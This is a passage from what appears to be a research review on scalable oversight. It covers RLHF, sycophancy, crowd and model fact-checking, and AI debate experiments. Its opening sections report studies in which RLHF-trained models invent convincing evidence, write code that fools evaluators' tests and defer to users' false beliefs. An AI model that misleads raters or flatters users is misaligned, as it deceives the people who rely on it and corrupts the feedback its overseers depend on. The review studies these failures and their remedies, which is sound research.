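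The researchers then had people judge the models' work from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task. Thirty-five people judged the reading answers; they could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students judged the programs and had ten minutes for each. In the table, a "wrong answer accepted" is a wrong answer that the evaluator judged correct.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
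|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than guessing between the two answers. They seemed to be trying at least as hard as before, since they took about as long and wrote slightly more tests for the programs. After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed the evaluators' tests despite being wrong.

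Wen and colleagues presented this as a result of ordinary RLHF, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code. The training program cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passages. They could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it, so being correct earned the chatbot little extra reward.

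Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward model, the full passages, a newer chatbot model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original setup. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain seems to have come from restoring the full text. With the passages cut, reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy, which suggests that the original result was fragile.

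They did not repeat the human evaluation, the task-specific version or the programming experiment. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, a less extreme restriction. Wen's team told them that the limited information was intentional, because real raters often can't check long documents. That reasonably describes some rating work, but the original paper doesn't mention these restrictions. The experiment is best read as evidence of what can happen when the reward cannot reflect whether answers are correct, but it is weak evidence of how often normal RLHF misleads people.

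Raters could miss invented references in the same way. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that somebody has to check an answer to tell whether it is really sourced or only looks sourced. People collecting preferences usually skip that check because it is expensive.

### Which stage of training produces sycophancy

Better rater judgements may not be enough to fix sycophancy that a model already has after pretraining. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters and were mostly from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not apply to the strongest current systems.

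The researchers gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". They measured both how far the sentence moved the model towards B, in log odds, and whether its answer changed. If a model favours the right answer over B by 3 and the sentence moves it by 2, its answer stays the same, but if it favours the right answer by only 1, its answer changes. Training that makes a model more confident can therefore make it look less sycophantic, even if the user's claim moves it just as much.

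Yao and colleagues found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. After pretraining, every model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor's claim than to an unreliable person's. The pretrained models rarely abandoned an answer just because the user objected, but all of them did so more often after later training. When the objection named an alternative, most of the models with later training gave up firmly held answers about as readily as uncertain ones.

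This suggests that later training teaches models to give in, but rater comparisons can't be the only cause, because some of the versions that gave in had learnt only from sample answers, before any preference training. Yao and colleagues also cite earlier studies that reached conflicting conclusions about where sycophancy begins, partly because they measured it differently. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identify five ways of measuring it and criticise the field for not checking whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

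### Modelling what raters know

One remedy is to change how the reward model interprets raters' choices. A 2024 workshop paper, *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, proposes adjusting the Bradley–Terry model for how well each rater's feedback is likely to match what they value, given their knowledge and judgement. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting reward models gave more weight to qualities such as factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods did. This is encouraging, but a reward model that gives more weight to accuracy can still be wrong about which answers are accurate.

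The choice of adjustment matters a great deal. A simple version could be

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(k\,(r_A - r_B) + b\,(g_A - g_B)\big)$$

where $k$ is the rater's sensitivity to real quality, $b$ is the bonus they give for agreement, and $g$ is 1 for an answer that agrees with the user and 0 otherwise. In the antibiotics example, setting both $k$ and $b$ to 1 recovers the truth, that the correct answer is better by 0.5. But if a developer assumes that the raters are merely insensitive, with $k$ at 0.5 and $b$ at 0, the model concludes that the flattering answer is better by 1.0. This is worse than making no adjustment.

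The raters' choices can't show which assumption is right, because both fit the 62% equally well. To estimate the bonus, a developer needs some comparisons with known answers, or evidence from questions that the raters understand well. The estimate doesn't have to be perfect, because with $k$ at 1, any estimate above 0.5 puts the correct answer first.

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose mathematically modelling what a person believes an AI system did and using that model to interpret their feedback. For example, if someone approves a faulty program because they think it works, their approval is good evidence that they want working programs but poor evidence that this one works. They analyse when such a model is enough to identify what people value, and suggest that large pretrained models could help to represent people's beliefs.

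### Giving raters better information

A developer can also try to prevent the mistake. The developer doesn't need to know which way raters err, but someone must know what information the raters lack and be able to supply it. In the rerun of the reading experiment, giving both the reward model and the chatbot the full passage made far more difference than the other changes. The rerun used no human raters, but a person who can't see the source has the same problem.

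People may also do better with help from a model, even an unreliable one. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people discussed difficult questions with a chatbot that often made mistakes. They were more accurate than the chatbot and substantially more accurate than they were alone. This result is old and doesn't show what happens when the person and the chatbot share a misconception. Other researchers have had two models argue opposite sides for the rater.

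Another option is to have experts check a sample, and *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) proposes a way to get more use from that sample. It estimates how individual labels affect the reward model, which lets a developer use expert feedback to analyse non-expert feedback. This requires experts who don't share the raters' error.

### Correcting the reward for a known bias

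If a developer knows that raters reward agreement, they can subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model more sycophantic:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the antibiotics example, this penalty is 0.5, which makes the rewards of the two answers equal. A model that starts by giving the flattering answer half the time would therefore keep doing so. The penalty has to be larger than 0.5 to make the correct answer more common, and 1.0 to remove the whole bias.

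To apply this penalty during training, the developer has to know that the user's belief is false, or the penalty would also discourage the chatbot from agreeing with users who are right. The developer also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which a chatbot can convey through framing or selective emphasis without stating it. Otherwise, strong training could teach the chatbot to flatter in ways the detector misses.

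Shapira and colleagues prove that their penalty changes the result of training as little as possible, but they haven't tested the penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a less precise penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* does not show how much of the benefit of preference training would remain in practice.

A single penalty may also miss some forms of sycophancy. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied three proposed types across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier that read only the model's replies identified the type 57.8% of the time, but the types were perfectly separable in the model's internal activity. Different inputs triggered each type most strongly, so some of this separation may reflect differences between the situations.

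Sharma and colleagues tried a much simpler correction. Before Claude 2's reward model scored a reply, they added an exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to give them. Drafts chosen using these scores were less sycophantic than those chosen using the ordinary scores. The developer had to know that sycophancy was the problem but did not need correct answers. The result suggests that the reward model could recognise the truth to some extent, but that its ordinary scores did not fully reflect this ability.

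On the hardest misconceptions, the researchers instructed a model to be sycophantic, had it write 4,096 drafts, and kept the one with the highest score. About 75% of the selected replies were sycophantic when the ordinary reward model did the scoring, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. Truthful drafts were therefore often available, but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher.

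Each of these corrections to the reward requires someone to have identified the bias. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that when tasks are hard to supervise, feedback is typically biased in unknown ways. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that the strain of distressing or stressful work could be one source of bias. If rested raters chose a correct answer 62% of the time and strained raters chose it 30% of the time, an equal mix of the two would choose it 46% of the time, and the reward model would rank the wrong answer first. Checking agreement between raters might not reveal the problem, because people working under the same conditions could shift in the same direction.

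These percentages are invented, and nobody has shown that strain affects preference data in this way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. Most of the public evidence about strain comes from people who moderate or label harmful content, and much less comes from people who compare chatbot answers. A direct test would require records of raters' workloads, breaks and earlier tasks, which public preference datasets usually leave out.

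## Studies comparing laypeople, fact-checkers and models on news and sources

To correct for a bias, a developer has to know which way raters err. For news, researchers usually treat professional fact-checkers' judgements as the standard and measure how closely ordinary people and language models match them. Small groups of ordinary people come surprisingly close on some articles. Models often agree with published ratings of news outlets, but it is hard to tell whether they assessed an outlet or repeated information about it from their training data.

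### Crowds rating news articles

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared 1,128 Americans recruited online with three professional fact-checkers on 207 articles. The articles came from a larger set supplied by Facebook, whose software had picked them because they concerned civic issues or health, were spreading widely or seemed likely to be misleading. The researchers dropped those that made no factual claim in the headline or opening sentence, then chose the 207 at random from the rest.

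Each layperson read only the headlines and openings of 20 articles, and half of the laypeople also saw the publisher's web address. They spent about 36 seconds on each article and answered seven questions about its accuracy, and the researchers averaged the answers into one rating. The fact-checkers rated all 207 articles after researching each one online.

The three fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average (0.69 on non-political articles and 0.56 on political ones). The fact-checkers also labelled each article true, misleading, false or "can't tell". All three chose the same label for 49% of articles, and all three chose different labels for 9%.

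The researchers then averaged the ratings of small crowds with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. The average rating from eight people who had seen the publisher correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not significantly below 0.62. Crowds that had not seen the publisher needed 12 people to get that close. With 22 people who had seen the publisher, the correlation was 0.66.

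They also tested whether the crowd could pick out the articles that most of the fact-checkers had called true, using the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that the crowd rates a randomly chosen true article higher than a randomly chosen other article, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the results for a crowd of about 26, with the range covering people who did and did not see the publisher.

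| Articles | AUC |
|---|---|
| All 207 | 0.83–0.86 |
| 102 on which the fact-checkers all agreed | 0.90–0.92 |
| 105 on which they disagreed | 0.74–0.78 |

Individuals often misjudged articles even when the crowd did well, so many of their errors must have cancelled out. People agreed with the fact-checkers more if they were Democrats rather than Republicans, knew more about politics, or scored higher on a test of reflective thinking. Yet crowds of 26 drawn only from these higher-agreement groups were not significantly better than mixed crowds. Their main advantage was that they needed only about half as many people to perform as well, as expected if the weaker raters' extra errors were mostly random.

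Allen and colleagues argue that partisan errors, though not random, cancel in a balanced crowd because the two parties err in opposite directions. This works in the United States because the parties are about equal in size, but the researchers warn that elsewhere a majority could endorse falsehoods about a minority. Balancing the crowd also doesn't correct false beliefs that both parties share.

### What it takes to match a fact-checker

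The claim that a dozen laypeople match a fact-checker is more generous to the crowd than it sounds. The 0.62 compares one fact-checker with another, whereas the crowd's figures compare it with the average of all three. An average is easier to match, because some of the fact-checkers' individual errors have cancelled. If the three correlate with one another at $r$, and a newcomer correlates with each of them at $c$, the newcomer's correlation with their average is

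$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{(1+2r)/3}}$$

With both values at 0.62, a fourth fact-checker would correlate at 0.72 with the average of the original three. The crowd of 22 correlated at 0.66, so it probably agreed with the fact-checkers slightly less than another professional would have. Allen and colleagues also had four experienced journalists check the same articles, and the journalists' average correlated at 0.81 with the fact-checkers' average.

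The fact-checkers' disagreement also limits how well anyone can score against them. If they are equally accurate and make independent errors, each one's ratings correlate with the truth at √0.62, or 0.79, and their average correlates with it at about 0.91. A perfect judge would therefore score only about 0.91 against that average, and a judge who scores 0.85 could be worse or better than the fact-checkers.

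The researchers had the fact-checkers discuss articles on which they differed, and found that the disagreements were reasoned rather than careless. Well-known fact-checking organisations also differ. Allen and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.66 between the ratings of FactCheck.org and PolitiFact, and another study in which agreement between organisations was as low as 0.47.

### Fresh news and online searches

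*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) reached a much less hopeful conclusion about newly published news. According to a summary from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, *Can ordinary users effectively fact check fake news in real time*, neither ordinary people nor machine-learning models built on their ratings could identify false and misleading stories effectively compared with professional fact-checkers.

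Of the models in these studies, those come closest to being trained on the judgements of the people under test. But a model that falls short of professional fact-checkers could still be more accurate than the laypeople it learnt from.

In *A Modest Ox* (2021), the same centre compares the two studies and describes Allen and colleagues' evidence as encouraging. Several differences in design could explain why the results diverge:

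- Timing. Godel and colleagues tested people on breaking news. In the other study, the fact-checkers finished in January 2020 and the laypeople rated the articles in February. Every article was therefore at least a few weeks old, and corrections had had time to spread.
- Choice of articles. Allen and colleagues discarded 299 of the 796 links from Facebook because the headline and opening made no factual claim. The remaining articles may have been easier to judge at a glance.
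- Yardstick. A correlation or an AUC measures whether the crowd puts articles in the right order. If a crowd gave every true article 6 out of 7 and every false one 5 out of 7, its AUC would be perfect, but anyone who took the ratings at face value would believe the false articles. In Allen and colleagues' data, the best cut-off was only slightly above the middle of the scale, so this problem seems to have been mild there.

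Crowds can sometimes judge claims about new topics. In *Can the crowd judge truthfulness?*, Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2021) found that online workers accurately judged very recent statements about COVID-19. The workers had to supply evidence for each judgement, which may have helped.

In five experiments, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) found that searching online to check a false story can make it seem more believable (*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*). One plausible reason is that a search about a new falsehood mostly returns other pages that repeat it.

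Searching had the opposite effect in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, where the average credibility rating that 104 people gave to misleading videos fell from 2.2 to 1.9 after they searched. These viewers were already sceptical, and by then they could presumably find plenty of accurate information about the virus. Giving raters a search engine is therefore risky unless they can easily find better information than they already have.

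### Trust in whole outlets

Rating outlets instead of articles avoids the problem of breaking news, because an outlet already has a record when it publishes a new story. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who also worked on the study of 207 articles, published research on this approach in 2019. According to Allen and colleagues' summary of that research and a later study, laypeople's average trust in outlets correlated very highly with fact-checkers' ratings. Telling people that their answers would affect what social media users saw made little difference to the results.

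But people overwhelmingly distrusted outlets they had never heard of. This leads them to share the same error about an accurate local website, because nearly everyone will be unfamiliar with it. An outlet's rating is also a rough guide to any one article, since the same outlet can publish good and bad work.

People can also trust familiar kinds of outlet too much. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave annotators pairs of web pages that contradicted each other about a claim and asked them to rate each source's credibility from 1 to 5. The annotators rated 95.8% of mainstream news sources as credible or neutral. The researchers compared the ratings with those of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates outlets for accuracy and political bias. Of the misleading sources that the site had flagged as unreliable, the annotators classed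 69.8% as trustworthy.

A reward model trained on such ratings would probably learn to give high scores to anything that looks like mainstream news. To do better, it would need information the annotators lacked, such as an outlet's history of corrections.

### Models rating news outlets

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about news outlets. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) asked six models from 2024 and 2025 to label 2,286 English-language outlets reliable or unreliable from the text of their homepages. It compared the labels with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news sites against set criteria.

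The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85–97% of the outlets it rated unreliable but were less accurate on those it rated reliable. GPT-4o mini labelled 32% of the reliable outlets unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. Among outlets that MBFC had also rated, the models were often more than 90% accurate on those with high or low credibility. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick labelled about three quarters of the medium-credibility outlets unreliable, though neither available label really fits these outlets.

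Among outlets that NewsGuard considered reliable, the models misclassified right-leaning ones as unreliable more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. They also tended to overestimate the reliability of centrist and left-leaning outlets. Loru and colleagues suggest that extremist rhetoric and misinformation often appear together in training text, so the models misclassify legitimate conservative journalism as conspiracy content when the vocabulary overlaps. They don't take the errors as evidence that the models hold partisan preferences.

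If that is right, the models have learnt a cue that works on average but consistently errs in one direction on one kind of outlet. A researcher can balance a human crowd by recruiting equal numbers from each party, but it's much harder to find models with opposite biases. The measured skew is also accurate only if NewsGuard's ratings are fair. If NewsGuard were too lenient towards the right, a neutral model would appear biased against the right.

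Different models seem to make similar mistakes. Yang and Menczer (2024), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, audited eight models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and found that the larger ones more often declined to rate an outlet because they had too little information. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, report that in a later version of the audit, nine models' ratings correlated with one another at 0.79 but with those of human experts at only about 0.50. They also report that the models favoured left-leaning outlets.

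Averaging those nine models would raise the correlation with experts only to about 0.55, because averaging wouldn't remove most of their errors. Disagreement among experts probably doesn't explain the shortfall. Eldifrawi and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.81 between MBFC's and NewsGuard's ratings. If the two make independent errors, a perfect judge's ratings would correlate with each of theirs at about 0.90.

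### Recalling a rating or judging the content

A model that has read experts' ratings of an outlet, or other people's comments about it, can match the experts without assessing the outlet itself. Loru and colleagues tested for this by giving models only an outlet's web address. The table gives two of the models' F1 scores against NewsGuard's ratings.

| Model | Web address only | Homepage text |
|---|---|---|
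| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.77 | 0.79 |

GPT-4o mini gained almost nothing from the homepage, while Gemini gained a little more. These gains are hard to interpret because a homepage usually names the outlet, which may help a model recall information about it from training data.

Loru and colleagues think the models rely on word associations and statistical patterns where an expert would apply explicit standards, and they coin the word "epistemia" for the resulting illusion of knowledge. Part of their evidence is the keywords the models gave as reasons, which for unreliable outlets included "misinformation" and the names of politicians. This evidence is indirect, since a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its rating. People in choice-blindness experiments have similarly justified choices they never made.

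Recall isn't always a worse method, because an outlet's reputation is evidence and professional fact-checkers also look up what others say about a site. But a model that depends on recall will be less reliable on new outlets, and it may miss a decline in an established one.

In a smaller test, Loru and colleagues had 50 Italian adults and a system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash follow the same procedure. Each picked and ranked five criteria, read an outlet's homepage and up to two articles, and decided whether the outlet was reliable. Across 27 Italian outlets, the people's verdicts were not meaningfully related to NewsGuard's. The model identified every unreliable outlet but often misjudged reliable ones, and it rated as unreliable 77% of the outlets that the people had called reliable.

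Catching every unreliable outlet is weak evidence of good judgement, because a model that rejected all outlets would do the same. It also doesn't show that a model can outperform its raters, since these 50 people had no part in training Gemini. The criteria that the people and the model used are more informative. Both put factual accuracy first, but the model also ranked disclosure of ownership highly, as professional fact-checkers do. The people paid more attention to tone and writing style, which a dishonest outlet can easily imitate.

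### Outlets that a model has not read about

The clearest way to separate judgement from recall is to hide the outlet's name and use articles published after the model's training. Eldifrawi and colleagues built a system that works like this:

1. Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, compares each of an outlet's articles with Google search results and labels it true, mixed or false. It also looks for propaganda, political bias and misleading headlines.
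2. The system gives recent articles more weight. An article from the same year as the outlet's newest one counts fully, one from the year before counts half, and one from two years before counts a third.
3. A decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no tests, turns these results into a rating of low, medium or high credibility. The researchers trained the tree on outlets that MBFC had already rated.

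They tested the system on 60 outlets, using only articles that appeared after Llama's release. Half of the outlets were also new. The system matched MBFC's rating for 92% of them. GPT-5.5, a much newer model from OpenAI, matched 55.7% when it relied on its training alone, compared with 33% for random guessing. On the wider dataset, GPT-5.5 improved only slightly, to 58.9%, when it had access to up to five articles per outlet.

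This is good evidence that a system can predict expert ratings from what an outlet publishes, without recalling its reputation, but not that Llama judges news better than GPT-5.5. The decision tree had learnt where MBFC draws the line between its categories from 240 other labelled outlets, and GPT-5.5 was not given those examples. A fairer test would give GPT-5.5 the same search results and labelled examples. The searches may also have turned up published fact-checks of some articles, in which case the system's ratings relied partly on other people's judgement.

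Most of the system's mistakes were on outlets with few articles in the dataset. MBFC gives Fox News a low rating, but the dataset contained only one Fox article, which was accurate and neutral, so the system gave the outlet a high rating. In the part of the data the researchers checked for errors, the system made none on outlets with at least eight articles.

Search results can also contradict each other. Ge and colleagues gave three open models passages from conflicting web pages and asked whether a claim was true. The table shows the models' accuracy on 611 claims when they answered directly, with and without MBFC's description of each source.

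| Model | Passages only | Passages with MBFC's descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 71.4% | 73.2% |
| Qwen-2 | 78.4% | 79.2% |
| Mistral | 77.6% | 79.9% |

Published source ratings improved results by only one or two points. About 80% of the claims were false, so a model that always answered "no" would have done about as well as the best of these three, though they did identify some of the true claims. Removing poorly rated sources beforehand made little difference, and Ge and colleagues suggest that it can also remove evidence a model needs to recognise a false claim.

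Four language-technology researchers tried the same task on 20 of the claims and were right about half the time, with or without MBFC's descriptions. This doesn't show that the models were better, because the researchers often answered "unsure" and the sample was tiny.

### Simulated crowds

If a crowd's strength comes from its variety, a model might imitate a crowd by answering in the roles of many different people. Costabile, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, using 70 political and social claims from 2022. They gave a model 50 profiles, with details such as age, education and political views, based on the 200 people in an earlier human study. Ten simulated raters judged each claim. The researchers compared the average simulated rating and the average human rating with professional fact-checkers' verdicts,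 first on a six-point scale and then on a true-or-false scale.

| Crowd | Correct out of 70, true or false | Correct out of 70, six-point scale | Agreement within the crowd, true or false |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62 | 33 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67 | 41 | 0.88 |
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 30 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | 33 | 0.93 |

The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha. The people agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, yet their average was right on 62 claims, so many of their errors must have cancelled out. The simulated raters nearly always agreed with each other, so a vote among ten of them can add little to asking the model once.

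Costabile and colleagues report that a simulated rater's accuracy hardly depended on its profile, and they interpret this as a sign that the simulated raters are free of human bias. It could equally mean that the profiles failed to reproduce how different people think. In that case, the whole simulated crowd shares the model's biases, with no opposing views to cancel them.

Only Llama clearly scored higher than the people, and its lead of five claims on the true-or-false test is not conclusive. Even if the two crowds differed only on those five claims, a 5–0 split would occur about 6% of the time between equally accurate crowds.

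The simulated raters also had help, because they chose their evidence from web pages that the human participants had found, and they read summaries of those pages by GPT-4o, a stronger model. The models may also have reproduced some of the fact-checkers' verdicts from their training data. The claims were from 2022, so the verdicts could have been online well before these models were released in 2023 and 2024.

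The 200 people in the original study didn't train any of the three models, so Llama's lead over them doesn't show whether a model can outperform its own raters. To test that, researchers could train a model on a crowd's ratings of some claims and compare it with the same crowd on claims that appeared later. They would also need to judge both against a better standard than one fact-checker's opinion.

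## Experiments with debate on contested claims

Averaging laypeople's ratings can bring them close to fact-checkers' ratings, but it doesn't improve each person's judgement. Debate is meant to improve that judgement before it becomes part of a training signal. It also lets researchers show people and models the same claims, with arguments for and against, and compare their verdicts with a known answer.

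In a debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question, usually over several rounds, and a judge who knows less than they do decides which is right. A rater who believes that antibiotics cure colds would see one model defend that belief and another explain that viruses cause colds. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 on the premise that refuting a lie is easier than lying convincingly, so even a poorly informed judge should tend to side with the truth.

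Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer the researchers assign and the judge can ask it questions. The assigned answer is right about half the time. This imitates the situation of a rater who reads a persuasive answer that nobody challenges.

### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested both protocols on people who disagreed about COVID-19. From 650 people surveyed in the United States, they chose 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective. The 121 claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral particles less effectively than surgical masks.

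Participants judged a claim true or false, then questioned either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or one copy acting as an adviser. After three rounds they judged the claim again. The models could quote from web pages, including unreliable ones that supported the false side, but participants had to judge from the models' arguments alone. The table shows participants' accuracy before and after the sessions, with 448 sessions of each kind.

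| Participants | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. Mainstream participants were 15.2 points more accurate after a debate than after a session with a single adviser. Among sceptics the difference was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). Debate's advantage was larger for mainstream participants mainly because the single adviser reduced their accuracy, but this difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

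The single adviser did badly because people often believed it when it was wrong. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that participants ended with the right answer in 84% of sessions when the adviser was right, but only 37% when it was wrong. If people trusted every adviser this much, one that was right more than about 70% of the time would lead to more accurate judgements than debate did. An ordinary chatbot may well be that reliable on many subjects, so an adviser that is right half the time is a weak baseline. Debate is more useful on the claims that a chatbot gets wrong.

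Debate also made people's confidence more realistic. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while the single adviser worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335.

The comparison between the protocols has a serious weakness because the debate participants were more practised and probably more careful. All 68 people took part in the single-adviser sessions first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The 7-point gain within the debate sessions doesn't depend on this comparison, but a more typical group of raters might gain less.

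The sceptics also started out almost as accurate as everyone else, so their general beliefs about the pandemic evidently did not lead them to many more wrong answers on these claims. The study therefore shows that debate can help people with strong opinions, but it is a weak test of whether debate can correct errors that those opinions cause.

### Model judges with human personas

Rahman and colleagues also had models judge debates about the same claims. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as the human participants. The researchers then gave it personas based on those participants, with details such as age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached 70.7% without a persona.

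It is odd that a model judges facts better when told to think like a person who may hold false beliefs about them. The persona may not fully explain the improvement, because the prompts with personas also had different rules for citing evidence, at least in the single-adviser sessions.

The result shows that a model can judge debates more accurately than a group of laypeople, but the model may not have learnt the answers from the arguments. The claims and their labels were public before OpenAI released GPT-4o, and the model's training data included far more about COVID-19 than most people have read. The laypeople were also not the raters who supplied the model's training signal.

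GPT-4o without a persona gave the same verdict as the human judge in 68% of debates. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed only about 58% of the time, so people and the model tended to get the same claims wrong. Perhaps some false arguments persuaded both, or some claims were hard. Either way, replacing human raters with a model would remove only some of their errors.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

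Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on ten scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft, chosen because most people know little about them. Each participant first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. They then chose between two more specific statements, read a debate about them in which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides, and chose again.

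The study had 507 human participants across five experiments, but the main results come from much smaller groups.

| What participants did | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate, then answered the same question again | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a question on a related topic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Questioned a single adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

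The 16-point gain from debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), with 19 people switching to the right answer and four to the wrong one. Two other groups, totalling 232 people, read debates before a group discussion. Their gains were smaller, at 11 and 4 points, and neither was significant. Across all three groups, accuracy rose by about 10 points, from 48% to 59%, which is probably a better estimate of the effect.

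The arguments seem to have given people information. Across the three groups, 35% of people who had been wrong changed their answer, compared with 16% of those who had been right. If people had simply guessed again, accuracy could also have risen towards 50% from its low starting point, but right and wrong answers would have changed equally often.

Carro and colleagues report that the benefit transferred to related topics, but their evidence is weak. Accuracy on the related questions was not significantly above chance (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests), with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 67%. The before and after figures also come from different questions. They note that accuracy was nearly the same as in the group that answered the original question again, but the uncertainty on that difference runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the benefit could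 have disappeared.

The people who began with a false general belief are the most relevant to shared error. Their accuracy on the specific statements rose from 20% to 44%, although the gain was not significant within this subgroup. Even if the gain is real, most of their choices were still wrong, so a reward model trained on those choices would usually still learn the false answer.

Voting has the same limit. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. A majority vote was right 43% of the time before the debate and 63% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised this to 65%. But where most of the group had started with the false general belief, the majority was right only 19% of the time before the debate and 42% after it. Debate can make voting useful by moving people from mostly wrong to mostly right, but it did not move these groups that far.

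### Why the model judges gained less

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to models weaker than Claude Opus 4.5. In one version, the models judged normally. In another, the prompt assigned half the judges the true general belief and half the false one.

| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
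| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

Among the judges with no assigned belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Among the judges with assigned beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o improved significantly.

The paper's title is about whether debate corrects a judge, and does not mean that people judge better than models. When judging normally, all five models in the table were far more accurate than the human participants, both before and after the debate. The models probably knew most of the facts already and had little to learn from the arguments.

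The assigned beliefs are a doubtful substitute for real ones. The researchers prompted each model to answer from its assigned perspective but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a model that kept giving the false answer may only have been playing its part. The answers are also less reliable because the researchers wrote the statements and no specialist checked them. For example, a specialist might dispute the "true" general statement that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs.

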